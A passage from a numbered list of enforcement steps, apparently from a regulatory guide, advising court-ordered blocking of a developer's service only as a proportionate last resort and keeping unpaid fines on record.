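6. Ask a court to block the service only if the likely harm is serious and the earlier steps have failed. The order should end when the developer complies.
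7. Keep any unpaid fine on record, in case the developer later opens an office or acquires property in the country.
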